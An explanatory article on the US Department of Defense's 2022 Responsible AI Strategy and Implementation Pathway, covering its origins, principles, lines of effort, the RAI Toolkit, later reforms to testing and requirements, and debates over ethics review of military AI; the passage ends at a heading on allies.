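# The US Department of Defense Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway (2022)

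## What is the Pathway, and where did it come from?

The Department of Defense's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Strategy and Implementation Pathway* (2022), or the Pathway for short, is the US military's plan for putting its ethical principles for artificial intelligence (AI) into practice. "Responsible AI" is the department's name for designing, developing, deploying and using AI in line with those principles. According to FCW's *The Pentagon's plan for 'responsible AI'* (2022), the 47-page plan came out on June 22, 2022. Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, signed it, but published accounts disagree about the day she did so, so the release date is safer to cite. The plan assigns 64 numbered tasks, called lines of effort, to named offices across the department. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which leads the department's AI policy, coordinates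 the work.

The department has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025, and in January 2026 it adopted an AI strategy that changed the official meaning of "Responsible AI." The Pathway still receives attention, though. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported on the office that oversees it. Oliverio (2026) covered the report for the defense press in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*.

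### The five principles of 2020

CDAO's *Department’s Responsible Artificial Intelligence Strategy and Implementation Pathway Maps the Journey* (2022), the announcement that accompanied the release, traces the Pathway to 2018. That year's National Defense Strategy called for lawful and ethical use of AI, and Congress told the department to develop ethical and legal policies for it. The Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers under former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, drafted the principles. The board spent 15 months consulting members of the public and experts in industry, government and universities, and sent its recommendations to Secretary of Defense Mark Esper in October 2019.

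Esper adopted five principles in February 2020. As set out in the Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence*, they are:

- Responsible: personnel exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and remain responsible for how the department develops, deploys and uses AI.
- Equitable: the department takes deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias in its AI.
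- Traceable: the relevant personnel understand the technology, how developers built it and how it operates, and auditors can examine the methods, data sources and design documents.
- Reliable: every AI capability has explicit, well-defined uses, and the department tests its safety, security and effectiveness within those uses for as long as the capability exists.
- Governable: the department engineers AI to do its intended job, with the ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences and to disengage or deactivate a deployed system that misbehaves. (The wording leaves open whether the machine or its operators hold these abilities.)

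The principles cover both combat and office work. They add to the law that already bound the armed forces, including the Constitution, the law of war and treaties. The department added them because the existing rules are neutral about technology, while AI raises its own ambiguities and risks.

The five sentences include no instructions for applying them, such as how much judgment is appropriate, how much testing is enough, or who decides. The manager of a program that forecasts demand for spare parts received the same text as the manager of a program that guides a missile. Esper's announcement made the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), which the department had set up in 2018, the focal point for implementation, but the principles included no tasks or dates for any other office.

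### Hicks's memo of May 2021

Hicks addressed that gap fifteen months after Esper's decision. In a memo to the department's senior leaders and commanders on May 26, 2021, she reaffirmed the five principles in almost identical wording and extended them from the technology to the department's "operating structures and organizational culture" (Department of Defense, 2021). The memo also set six priority areas, which Hicks called foundational tenets, and the Pathway later grouped all 64 of its lines of effort under them.

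| Tenet | What Hicks directed | Lines of effort in the Pathway |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible AI Governance | Oversight and accountability in each component and across the department, with clear policies and incentives | 16 |
| Warfighter Trust | Education and training, and a testing framework that includes real-time monitoring, measures of an algorithm's confidence and feedback from users | 10 |
| AI Product and Acquisition Lifecycle | Tools, policies and guidance for managing risk from an AI product's design through its purchase and use | 9 |
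| Requirements Validation | Responsible AI as part of the formal statement of what a new capability must be able to do | 4 |
| Responsible AI Ecosystem | Cooperation with other agencies, universities, industry and allies, and the promotion of shared international norms | 12 |
| AI Workforce | Recruiting, training and keeping people who understand Responsible AI | 13 |

A component, in the department's vocabulary, is one of its major parts, such as a military service, a combatant command or a defense agency.

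Hicks also created the Responsible AI Working Council to write the plan. Its members came from the military departments, the Joint Staff, Special Operations Command, the offices of the under secretaries, the general counsel, the inspector general, the chief tester of weapons and several other offices. They were colonels, Navy captains or civilians of equivalent rank. The offices had 14 days to name their representatives, and the JAIC then had 30 days to train them. People of that rank can speak for their offices and negotiate a text, but they cannot order another office to spend money, which matters because the plan assigns tasks to so many organizations.

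The council's main task was to produce a strategy with "executable and practical actions," each with a timeline and, where applicable, a metric. Hicks wanted a first version in 90 days and the final one in 150, by late October 2021, but the final Pathway appeared about eight months late. The council also had to produce a framework for finding and managing Responsible AI experts, and a report on building Responsible AI into purchasing.

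### The office in charge

During those eight months the department replaced the JAIC, which Hicks's 2021 memo had made the coordinator of the effort. On December 8, 2021, Hicks announced a new post, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer, with its own office (both are abbreviated CDAO). The office opened on February 1, 2022. A second memo, the Department of Defense's *Initial Operating Capability of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer* (2022), completed the arrangement and named John Sherman as acting head.

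The new office, the CDAO, absorbed or took charge of four older ones. It absorbed the JAIC and inherited the JAIC's legal authorities. The Council on Foreign Relations described the Defense Digital Service as working on digital solutions to the department's internal data and security problems, while the Chief Data Officer managed and coordinated data. The fourth was the Office of Advancing Analytics, which was part of the comptroller's organization and housed the department's Advana data platform. It was not in the December memo and was added in February. In its timeline, the CDAO describes the four in 2021 as separate organizations that collaborated on digital transformation.

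The merger was incomplete because a statute required the Chief Data Officer to report through the department's Chief Information Officer. Hicks could align the post with the CDAO but not fully subordinate it, so she asked for draft legislation to fix the problem. The CDAO itself reported directly to Hicks, which put the coordinator of Responsible AI closer to the top of the department than before. But the office was a few months old when the plan came out, and it was also responsible for data policy, shared digital infrastructure and the spread of proven AI tools.

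### How the Pathway is built

The strategy half of the Pathway gives the reasons for Responsible AI and describes the end state the department hopes to reach. The implementation half sets a goal for each tenet, divides each goal into lines of effort, and assigns each line of effort to one or more offices.

For example, one entry under the acquisition tenet aims to have developers and buyers consider the risks of AI from the start of a project. To that end, the Department of Defense ordered a toolkit for people who buy AI. It was to include standard contract language that lets the government test a vendor's system independently and obtain a remedy if the department cannot use that system in line with the ethical principles. The entry recognizably derives from the "reliable" principle, but it sets a task that an official can finish, and an auditor can later check whether the toolkit exists.

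The counts in the table roughly show where the council put its effort. Governance, outside partnerships and the workforce account for 41 of the 64 lines. Requirements validation, the stage at which the military decides what a system must be able to do, has four. The counts are a poor measure of importance, since one change to the requirements process could affect every new AI program, while a dozen conferences would affect few. Still, the distribution fits a plan that aims to change the organization as much as the technology it uses.

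Most lines of effort have no fixed deadline. The responsible offices were to set their own, although Hicks had directed the council to supply timelines. That choice is defensible because a testing office knows better than a drafting committee how long a new testing method takes. But without a common calendar, people outside an office can't easily tell whether a task is late or just scheduled for later.

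The Pathway's formula for management, "centralized coordination, decentralized execution," follows the same thinking. The CDAO, working with the council, tracks the overall effort, shares tools and looks for gaps and duplication. The services, commands and agencies do the work inside their own programs. A department of this size probably had little alternative, since these components own the programs, the budgets and most of the engineers. But the arrangement makes the CDAO dependent on their cooperation. The Council on Foreign Relations made a similar point about the new office in general, arguing that its success in spreading AI would depend on close relationships with the services and combatant commands.

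Safeguards under the Pathway also vary with risk and technical maturity. A tool that sorts maintenance records can do little harm if it errs, so it needs lighter checks than software that helps identify targets. An early laboratory prototype needs lighter checks than the same software when it is about to go to a combat unit. This spares low-risk projects excessive paperwork. It also depends heavily on the first judgment of how risky a project is, and the people who make that judgment may want the project to move quickly.

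### Ethics as a route to faster adoption

The Pathway mainly argues that ethical safeguards speed up the military's use of AI. On the day of its release, the CDAO quoted Lloyd Austin, then secretary of defense, denying that the department had to choose between advanced technology and its values. The office called Responsible AI "a journey to trust."

The reasoning is roughly that commanders will not rely on a system whose behavior they cannot predict. Tests within defined uses, good documentation and trained operators give them grounds for confidence, which makes them more willing to use the system. Skipping the tests saves time in development but loses it later, when units don't use the system. In the 2021 memo, Hicks applied the same logic beyond the armed forces, including the confidence of the American public and stronger partnerships abroad among the expected gains from a trusted approach.

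The argument works best where distrust keeps AI out of use. Where the obstacle is a slow contract or poor data, more testing adds time without removing the obstacle, and neither Hicks's memo nor the CDAO's announcement contains figures showing which obstacle is larger. People can also trust a system that isn't trustworthy. A crew under pressure may rely on an unreliable system because it was right the last few times, and adoption then proceeds quickly without any help from ethics. Hicks's phrase for the goal, "trusted and trustworthy AI capabilities," covers both conditions, but only trustworthiness depends on the quality of the system, and it is harder to establish than trust.

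### What legal force does it have?

The Pathway is guidance, as the CDAO itself called it. The department codifies its standing rules in documents called issuances. The current edition of the rules for these, the Department of War's *DoW Issuances Program* (2026), lists five kinds: directives, instructions, manuals, directive-type memorandums (temporary rules for urgent matters) and administrative instructions. Issuances go through legal review and formal coordination with the offices they affect. A memo signed by the secretary or deputy secretary, such as Hicks's 2021 memo, can establish policy outside that process, but it is not an issuance. The Pathway, which Hicks also signed, carries out that memo and is not a directive or an instruction either.

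An office that neglected its lines of effort under the Pathway would have been disregarding the deputy secretary's wishes, a serious matter in a hierarchy, but it would not have been breaking a standing regulation. Such direction also tends to weaken once the official who gave it has left.

The position became firmer for weapons in January 2023, when the Department of Defense's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) required AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be consistent with both the ethical principles and the Pathway. The directive does not cover cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms or systems that are not weapons, so it does not apply to most of the department's everyday AI. Much of the Pathway consists of tasks for offices, such as developing a training course, and it is not obvious how a weapon can be consistent with those. The directive addresses this by assigning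 the CDAO and the under secretary for research and engineering to work out "concrete, testable requirements" for implementing the principles and the Pathway.

The Department of Defense issued the CDAO's permanent charter, *Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer* (2024), in November 2024. It canceled the office's founding memos but left the May 2021 memo and the Pathway in place. It also put the CDAO in charge of policy on AI assurance (showing that AI systems perform safely and as required), a job that includes applying the ethical principles. The charter mentions "responsible AI practices" but does not name the Pathway. On an undated, non-binding web page, CDAO's *Responsible AI*, the office states that it neither develops nor deploys AI that is inconsistent with the principles.

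The charter gave the CDAO the power to issue instructions, which could turn guidance into rules. Under the Department of War's 2026 edition, only a principal staff assistant, one of the senior officials who head the department's main policy areas, may approve an instruction. The CDAO held that status in 2022 and in the 2024 charter, but is not on the 2026 list.

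## What did the Pathway require of AI systems?

Three of the six tenets concern the AI systems themselves: Warfighter Trust (lines of effort 2.1.1 to 2.2.3), AI Product and Acquisition Lifecycle (3.1.1 to 3.2.6) and Requirements Validation (4.1.1 to 4.2.3). They account for 23 of the Pathway's 64 lines of effort. In these, Hicks directed offices to produce test methods, contract clauses, documents and training, which program managers would apply to their own systems. None of the 23 sets a technical standard, such as a maximum error rate.

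The Pathway scales safeguards to risk. Suppose the Army wants software that scans drone video for mobile missile launchers and marks them for an analyst, who decides what happens next. Soldiers may die if the software misses a launcher, and civilians may die if it marks a passenger bus as one. The software would therefore need stricter safeguards than a lower-risk tool.

### From design to use

At the design stage, the Army states what the tool must do, and the lines on requirements validation (4.1.1 to 4.2.3) apply. In 2022 the Joint Requirements Oversight Council, which consists of the services' vice chiefs under the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, validated major requirements through the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System (JCIDS). Under the Pathway, the council was to issue a memorandum that would bring Responsible AI into this process. Other offices were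 to build a repository of requirements that programs could reuse and testers could check. Testers could check a requirement that the tool find a stated share of launchers in named kinds of weather and terrain, but not a requirement that it "be reliable."

In DefenseScoop's *Pentagon reaches important waypoint in long journey toward adopting 'responsible AI'*, Kim Crider, a retired major general then at the consulting firm Deloitte, named the council's memorandum as one of the tasks that could change the whole organization. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution was more doubtful about shared repositories in general. She said they need cloud computing and fail if offices keep their data separate and restrict access to open applications.

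The lifecycle lines (3.1.1 to 3.2.6) matter most during development, although they continue into the system's use. If a company builds the launcher tool, the contract largely determines what the Army can find out about it later. The standard contract language was to cover data rights as well as independent government testing and remediation. Without data rights, the Army might have the vendor's accuracy figure but be unable to check it or retrain the tool on its own footage. The developers would also fill in a data card, which records where the training data came from and what they leave out, and a model card, which records the model's purpose, test results and known limits. A data card could show that all the training footage came from deserts in summer.

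The Pathway covered testing under Warfighter Trust (2.1.1 to 2.2.3). It called for a common test framework, a toolkit for testers, suitable test ranges, and methods for detecting both hostile attacks on a system and its gradual degradation. Much of this did not yet exist. Gregory Allen, a former director of strategy and policy at the JAIC, told DefenseScoop that the department generally lacked mature procedures for proving that AI met the standards for safety-critical work. He expected early investment in testing to prevent a later bottleneck in which promising systems had to wait for testing capacity.

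The same tenet covers deployment and use. Before the Army fields the tool, analysts need training in its limits, and someone needs a working way to switch it off. Afterwards the Army has to keep monitoring the tool, because an enemy can repaint or cover its launchers, and a unit may take the tool to a country where the terrain looks different.

### Trust and "justified confidence"

The Pathway names trust as the desired end state of Responsible AI and mentions it dozens of times, but DefenseScoop noted that it does not clearly define the term. Jane Pinelis, then the department's chief of AI assurance, told the outlet that people in her field tried not to use the word because it had something like 300 definitions, most of them qualitative, and testers wanted something objective. They preferred "justified confidence," meaning confidence based on evidence from tests and measurements.

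An analyst might trust the launcher tool after a week of correct marks, but justified confidence would require results from a lot of footage, recorded in mission-like conditions, that show how often the tool errs and on what. Pinelis still used "trust" for whether soldiers actually rely on their equipment, which she could measure, and for allies' belief that the United States will not field weapons that cause friendly fire.

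When the JAIC created the assurance post, Pinelis told DefenseScoop that a warfighter, an acquisition official and an international ally each need different evidence. For the launcher tool, the analyst would want to know which images it gets wrong, and the buyer would want to know whether it meets the contract.

Researchers at the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a federally funded center that supports the department's testers, took a similar view. They argued that the department's limited ability to understand and describe trustworthiness was holding back systems close to fielding more than any lack of trustworthiness was, and that developers should stop talking about "building in trust." They judged transparency by its effects, so an explanation from the machine is useful when it helps people rely on the system to the right degree or gives stakeholders more confidence in the claims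 made for it. An explanation that led analysts to accept the launcher tool's wrong marks would not meet the first criterion.

### Are the principles too loose to implement?

The ethical principles were also vaguely worded. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) welcomed the Pathway's clear direction, but argued in a 2022 paper that the five principles were not sufficient for implementing Responsible AI. She said engineers, testers, policymakers and operators needed terms that each named a single idea, and that several of the principles combined more than one.

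Probasco's best example is "reliable." The department's definition covers safety, security and effectiveness, which engineers have to verify separately. Security may require experts in hacking, while safety may concern what a system does when it loses communications. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that leads US work on technical standards, defined "reliability" more narrowly in its draft framework for managing AI risk, as the ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions. Probasco imagined an algorithm that at first recognizes missile carriers correctly 99.99 percent of the time and later only 98 percent, mistaking the rest for vehicles such as buses. That decline is a loss of reliability in NIST's sense. The department's definition does require testing throughout a system's life, so a careful tester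 would probably catch the problem, but it gives contract writers no precise term for it.

Probasco therefore proposed that the department take over most of NIST's vocabulary:

| Department's principle | Proposal | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible | Keep | Military commanders answer for their judgment in a way that NIST's "accountability" does not capture |
| Traceable | Keep | The department can order its personnel to understand a system, while NIST can only advise |
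| Reliable | Use NIST's "reliability," with separate terms for safety and security | Each quality needs its own tests |
| Governable | Use NIST's "safe," with "accuracy" for the system's intended function | NIST's description of safety already includes the ability to shut a system down |
| Equitable | Use NIST's "managing bias" | Bias needs attention throughout a system's life |

The proposal on bias would apply, for example, to a system that is rightly biased toward one region's woodland camouflage but performs badly in another region, where soldiers would have to manage the bias far from the engineers who built it. Probasco also wanted the department to adopt six terms that its principles left out or only implied: accuracy, robustness, transparency, explainability, interpretability and privacy. Explainability concerns how an algorithm works, and interpretability concerns what its output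 means to the person using it. An analyst with seconds to decide mostly needs interpretability. A commander reviewing a slower recommendation may also want explainability, to question the assumptions behind the recommendation.

The case for shared terms is strong where the department buys from companies that already use NIST's, but weaker for "governable." The department's principle requires the ability to deactivate a misbehaving system, whereas NIST's draft only lists shutdown among the approaches that "often relate to" safety, so adopting NIST's term could turn a requirement into a suggestion. NIST's definitions also don't set thresholds, so someone still has to decide whether 98 percent is good enough for a launcher detector. Probasco herself warned that even the best terms cannot prevent disaster if officials treat requirements and risk management as box-checking. She also left policymakers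 to define two of the hardest phrases, "relevant personnel" and "appropriate understanding," both from the principle she wanted to keep as "traceable."

CDAO adopted part of the idea. The department's later toolkit is based on CDAO's guide to AI risk, which uses NIST's seven dimensions of risk, including privacy, explainability and the management of harmful bias. But the toolkit keeps the original wording of all five department principles.

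### The Responsible AI Toolkit

CDAO published its main product under these tenets, a public toolkit, on November 14, 2023, nearly 17 months after the Pathway. CDAO's announcement, *Responsible AI Toolkit* (2023), called it a key deliverable of the Pathway. The toolkit is a website with a long set of questions for AI projects and a list of more than 70 tools that help teams answer them. CDAO's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle* described it as a "minimum viable product," or basic first version. Most of the tools were open-source products from industry, and CDAO expected to replace many of them with its own.

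The questions form an assessment called SHIELD, an acronym for six activities. In plain terms, a team identifies the rules and risks that apply, chooses ways to measure them, fixes problems, evaluates progress, keeps records and monitors the system in use. CDAO spreads this work over seven stages, which the Army's team would go through roughly as follows.

1. Intake: The team looks up lessons from earlier projects, identifies the relevant laws and policies, consults the people with a stake in the tool and pins down its exact use. It then decides whether to go on.
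2. Ideation: The team turns the Army's need into technical requirements and works out how to measure and handle each type of error. It also writes "statements of concern," which are short descriptions of risks or opportunities. One might state that the tool could mistake buses for launchers. The team tracks each statement from then on.
3. Assessment: The team explores its data and checks whether AI suits the job at all.
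4. Development or acquisition: The developers build in features that will later help to show how well the system works.
5. Testing: Testers try the components singly and together. CDAO lists altered inputs, deliberate attacks, poisoned data, changes in the data over time and human error among the conditions to test.
6. Integration and deployment: The team tests the tool on the hardware that soldiers will use, trains them and checks whether the training worked. CDAO also has it set up incident reporting and consider what protection whistleblowers have.
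7. Use: The team watches for falling performance and for analysts whose own skills have faded. It keeps procedures for deactivating the tool or returning to an earlier version, and it plans for the tool's retirement. Near misses go into a repository for other projects.

The introduction to CDAO's *Responsible AI Toolkit* uses object detection to show how a principle becomes a technical task. To apply "governable," which includes detecting unintended consequences, a project can use tools that estimate how competent the system is in a particular case. Some measure the system's uncertainty, and others detect inputs unlike its training data. With such a tool, the Army's software could warn an analyst that its training data included no snow, instead of marking a snow-covered truck with unwarranted confidence. This covers only part of the principle, since the analyst must still notice the warning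 and be able to stop the system.

Some questions are labeled "gates," meaning that a team should settle them before moving to the next stage. A shorter edition of the toolkit contains only the most critical gates. In some cases the project team has to define what passing means, including the measures and thresholds. This makes sense because CDAO cannot set one error rate for both missile launchers and spare parts, but it also lets the people who want to proceed decide what is good enough. CDAO planned to add benchmarks for common uses and a tool for assigning responsibility for the gates.

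The toolkit is voluntary and has no legal or policy authority of its own. CDAO argues for using it because a team that has answered its questions already holds much of the paperwork needed for legal reviews and for permission to operate on military networks. CDAO reads the department's directive on autonomous weapons as requiring projects to show that they have plans for consistency with the principles and the Pathway, and it offers the toolkit for that purpose. CDAO points out that if the Army built its software into an autonomous weapon that had passed the directive's senior review, and then retrained the software to find substantially different targets, the weapon could need a new review before development and another before fielding.

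The first version lacked several items that Hicks had ordered. CDAO listed the templates for data and model cards, and the acquisition toolkit with standard contract language, as plans for the near future. By August 2024, the office was presenting the RAI Toolkit as an organizing framework for work across the department. The slides for that presentation, *The DoD's Approach to Responsible AI and the RAI Toolkit* (2024), from CSIAC, one of the department's information centers, list test software, data and model cards, and dashboards for executives to track compliance and risk.

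The first toolkit also included a promise of material on generative AI, which produces text, images or code. CDAO dates version 1.0 of a separate generative AI toolkit to December 2024. That month, the department also issued DoD Manual 5000.101, on operational and live-fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. As a formal department issuance, the manual has an authority over testers that neither toolkit has.

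### The changes of 2025

Less than six months later, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth cut the staff of the office that oversees operational testing, in which military users try a system under realistic conditions. The office had already recognized that it needed methods for assessing the operational and ethical performance of AI. In his May 27, 2025 memo, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*, Hegseth wrote that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" in the office that slowed weapons delivery. According to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025), the office had 94 staff and would keep 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader.

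Hegseth expected the cuts to the Pentagon's test office to save $300 million a year. Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Pressed by Democrats Over Cuts to Pentagon Test Office* (2025) reported that Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, both Democrats, called the weakening of the office "dangerous" in October. They warned that it put oversight of about $74.5 billion in spending at risk.

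Auditors later found evidence for part of that concern. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) reports that the office's authorized civilian positions fell from 89 in May 2025 to 30 in June, then rose to 45 by January 2026. The number of programs it oversaw dropped from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025, for several reasons. GAO found that the reorganization streamlined some processes, but that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programs.

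GAO's figures cover weapons in general, so they do not measure how much AI testing the department lost. The Pathway's tasks are still clearly at risk, because testing AI takes specialist knowledge that a smaller staff is less likely to have. The office is also under orders to drop work that no statute requires, so it has little reason to protect tasks that come from a deputy secretary's plan. GAO asked whether Congress needs explicit rules to keep the office overseeing programs outside the largest category, including those on a faster acquisition track. Software such as the launcher tool could easily be among those programs.

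The requirements process changed even more. On August 20, 2025, Hegseth and his deputy, Steve Feinberg, ordered the end of JCIDS. The order let the services set their own requirements again after 22 years, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Hegseth Cuts JCIDS in Move to Speed Weapons Development*. The Department of War's *Reforming the Joint Requirements Process to Accelerate Fielding of Warfighting Capabilities* (2025), a memo dated November 7, directs the Joint Requirements Oversight Council to stop validating the services' requirements to the extent that the law allows. Instead, the council ranks the military's most pressing operational problems each year. The Joint Staff was to rescind the JCIDS instructions and manuals within 120 days, and the memo forbids new layers of review that might slow the fielding of technology.

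The memo does not mention AI, but it removes most of the mechanism behind the Pathway's fourth tenet. In 2022 a memorandum from the council could have influenced requirements in every service, because the council had to approve them. Now the Army would approve its own requirements for the launcher tool in most cases. A new joint board can change or end a service's requirement, but only by exception. Officials who resented JCIDS for being slow had reason to welcome the reform, and faster approval could also get improved AI, including safer versions, to units sooner. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon terminating JCIDS process as part of larger acquisition reform memo* (2025) nonetheless quotes one service official asking, "Are we moving faster in the right direction?"

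A repository of testable requirements would arguably be more useful under the new arrangement, since each service could borrow requirements from it instead of writing its own. The service that wants a system now largely decides whether the program uses such a repository.

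## What did the Pathway require of the department and its partners?

The remaining 41 lines of effort concern people and institutions, and fall under the tenets on governance (1.1.1 to 1.4.2), the Responsible AI ecosystem (5.1.1 to 5.3.3) and the AI workforce (6.1.1 to 6.3.3). The technical tasks depend on them, because a voluntary toolkit has little effect unless someone in each service has the authority to require its use and the training to understand its results.

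### Leads, metrics and complaints

The Pathway (Department of Defense, 2022) required every organization on the Responsible AI Working Council to designate or hire a Responsible AI lead with "adequate authorities, staffing, and resources." The leads would carry out the plan inside their own components and report progress and obstacles to the council. The council would become permanent and answer to the CDAO's four-star-level governing council, and serious problems could go on to the deputy secretary. This partly made up for the modest rank of the Working Council's members, since a colonel who could not persuade another office to pay for test equipment could raise the problem with more senior officials who could.

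The CDAO had to develop metrics for the adoption of Responsible AI across the department, and the components had to develop their own to match. The metrics were to include progress on the lines of effort, which is probably the easiest part to count. An office can report that it has appointed a lead or finished a course without knowing whether its launcher-detection software makes fewer dangerous mistakes. Gregory Allen, the former JAIC official, told DefenseScoop that it was "no easy task" to build a structure in which leaders can "know and show" that all AI work is ethical in a department of millions of people.

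The leads also had to find ways for users and developers to report concerns about how the department applies its principles. An analyst who keeps seeing buses marked as launchers might notice a fault long before the next formal test. At least once a year, the leads would send the CDAO any such concerns, failure modes, ways to reduce risk and good examples of AI use. The CDAO would keep the best examples in a central repository. A yearly report can spread lessons but is far too slow for a dangerous fault. For those faults, a task under Warfighter Trust called for a process that operators could use to report changes in a system's performance. None of these tasks assigns anyone to investigate a complaint.

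GAO reported in 2026 that policies at the department and three other agencies did not require them to collect lessons learned from AI purchases. As a result, their officials were not prepared to share that knowledge through a government-wide repository. That repository is separate from the one in the Pathway, so the finding does not show whether the CDAO built its own.

Some of the governance tasks strengthened offices that already had power. The inspector general, the privacy and civil liberties office and the testing offices had to bring in enough expertise to oversee AI. The under secretary for policy had to include Responsible AI in the Defense Planning Guidance, which steers the components' budgets, so that they would plan for staff, tools, training and the monitoring of fielded systems. This may be the most practical of the governance tasks, since the leads can do little without money.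 The leads also had six months from the Pathway's approval, one of the plan's few fixed deadlines, to report major barriers such as missing infrastructure for audits.

### An inventory of the department's AI

Line 1.2.4 required the leads to report all AI activities to the CDAO, with their budget lines, planned funding and outside partners, for an inventory that Congress had requested. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2022), published three months before the Pathway, found that the first version of this inventory left out classified activities and that the department had no full plan for completing it. GAO later closed its recommendation on the plan after the department gave the White House budget office a roadmap with milestones and dates, but the closure does not confirm that the inventory is complete.

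Most federal agencies must also report an inventory of their AI uses, but the law exempts the department. CDAO's *Statement on DoD's Compliance with M-24-10 and Transparency of AI Use* (2024) announced that the office was building an internal inventory. The office was also identifying uses that might affect people's rights or safety, to apply the risk practices in M-24-10, the budget office's memorandum on federal AI. An internal inventory helps officials manage risk, but outsiders cannot use it to check their work. The budget office replaced M-24-10 in April 2025.

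The department has not yet defined the roles of the services and other organizations that work together on AI, as GAO recommended in 2022. Officials planned to define them in a directive that would follow the CDAO's charter of November 2024. They had not published the directive by August 2025, when the department realigned the CDAO and told the under secretary for research and engineering to update the charter. In August 2026 officials estimated that they would finish the directive and the updated charter by April 2027, almost five years after the Pathway assigned its tasks.

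### Should weapons have a separate ethics review?

Under line 1.4.1, the CDAO, the military departments' leads, the policy office and the general counsel were to explore whether the department needed a new procedure to check that "warfighting capabilities" were consistent with the ethical principles. They would then send the deputy secretary a recommendation that covered gaps in the existing processes and the delay a new review might cause. They also had to consider whether the legal reviews that weapons already go through could cover part of this check.

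Allen strongly favored updating the existing processes. He told DefenseScoop that the department should build Responsible AI "into — not on top of" the institutions that already keep its conduct lawful, safe and ethical. Legal reviews and safety standards apply to weapons with or without AI, and program managers already know how to satisfy them. A separate ethics board would need its own staff and schedule, and engineers might see ethics as the board's job.

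Michael Meier, the Army's senior civilian adviser on the law of war, argued that the legal review could not be the main process used, although it is the most obvious existing one. He gave three reasons in a post for the Lieber Institute's *Responsible AI Symposium*, a series from the US Military Academy at West Point.

The Army generally reviews a weapon's legality early in development and again before it awards the first production contract, but AI needs attention throughout. The lawyers who do these reviews are also not ethicists. They ask whether a specific rule prohibits the weapon, whether its intended use would cause superfluous injury and whether it is inherently indiscriminate. A weapon could pass all three tests even if nobody had documented its training data, which the "traceable" principle covers. Meier wanted a senior team of policy leaders, technologists, lawyers and ethicists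 to lead the work instead.

Meier considered the third reason, that much military AI is not a weapon, the most important. At an Army demonstration in 2020, three linked systems cut the time from detecting a target to choosing a weapon from 20 minutes to 20 seconds. TITAN, a ground station, turned data from satellites and other sensors into targeting information. Prometheus helped identify the targets, and FIRESTORM matched them to available weapons. In 2020, FIRESTORM found six ways to strike a particular target, and the following year it found 21. A commander still made the choice, so none of the three systems required a weapons review. Software that only marks launchers for an analyst would not require one either.

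Merel Ekelhof, a foreign exchange officer at the CDAO, argued more broadly in the same Lieber Institute series that no single step can deliver Responsible AI, whether an ethical review before fielding, a test or a commander's final check. The principles are meant to guide everyone who works on a system, from the engineers to its users.

Meier and Ekelhof argue well against relying on a single review, but less convincingly against having any review. Unlike guidance spread over dozens of jobs, a review can stop a system that earlier stages let through. Meier's third reason lends some support to a new procedure, because "warfighting capabilities" is a wider term than "weapons." A review designed around the wider term could cover systems like FIRESTORM that the lawyers never see. Allen's approach could cover them too, but only if the department also built the principles into its testing and safety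 processes.

The department does not appear to have published a recommendation or a decision on line 1.4.1. In practice, it used the next line in the plan to follow Allen's approach for autonomous weapons.

### The revised weapons directive

Line 1.4.2 of the Pathway required the policy office to work with the CDAO to add guidance on the ethical principles to Directive 3000.09, the department's policy on autonomy in weapons. The directive, which dates from 2012, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." Most new autonomous weapons also need approval from a panel of senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The Pathway also required the policy office to consider what more these officials would need to see to apply the principles.

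The department issued the revised directive in January 2023, seven months after the Pathway. The directive requires consistency with the principles and the Pathway, and senior officials must examine the plans for achieving it. They can therefore hold up a weapon whose developers have no credible plan for, say, detecting and stopping unintended behavior, and the department did not have to create another board. Outsiders can check this result more easily than the results of most other lines of effort.

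However, most military AI never goes before that panel. Semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that a person has selected, generally do not need the senior review. For software outside the directive, such as tools that only advise people, the components' leads, testers and program managers choose which safeguards to apply.

### Government, industry and universities

The tenet on the Responsible AI ecosystem starts with coordination across the government. The CDAO and the components' leads were to meet regularly with the ethics team of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence to keep the department's AI ethics principles compatible with those of the intelligence agencies. Intelligence agencies and military units often share imagery and the software that analyzes it, and conflicting rules would leave developers unsure which to follow.

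The leads and the CDAO also had to coordinate with the White House and other federal bodies. By late 2024, according to the CDAO, this work included co-chairing a White House working group on risk management that was adapting the department's Responsible AI Toolkit for civilian agencies.

The Pathway required the department to inform Congress about the principles and support "appropriate" oversight of its AI. It also required a legislative strategy with consistent messages and "advocacy to Congress." Any large agency does both, but the two roles are hard to reconcile because members following the plan's progress need to hear about delays as well as the agreed message. The Pathway also called for a public-affairs strategy, with speeches, press releases and opinion articles on the department's progress.

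The tasks for industry and universities mostly concerned funding and expertise. The research office and the CDAO would give the White House a ranked list of research gaps, to encourage funding from civilian agencies such as the National Science Foundation. The research office would also look for ways to fund joint development of tools, and the department's AI advisory board would include experts in privacy, civil liberties and data ethics. Steve Escaravage of Booz Allen Hamilton, a large defense contractor, told DefenseScoop that industry had a responsibility to supply the next layer of standards and practices. Companies know the technology best, but they also have an interest in standards that their products already meet. The Pathway called for standard contracts to give the government the right to test those products independently, which is a useful check on that interest.

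### Allies and international norms

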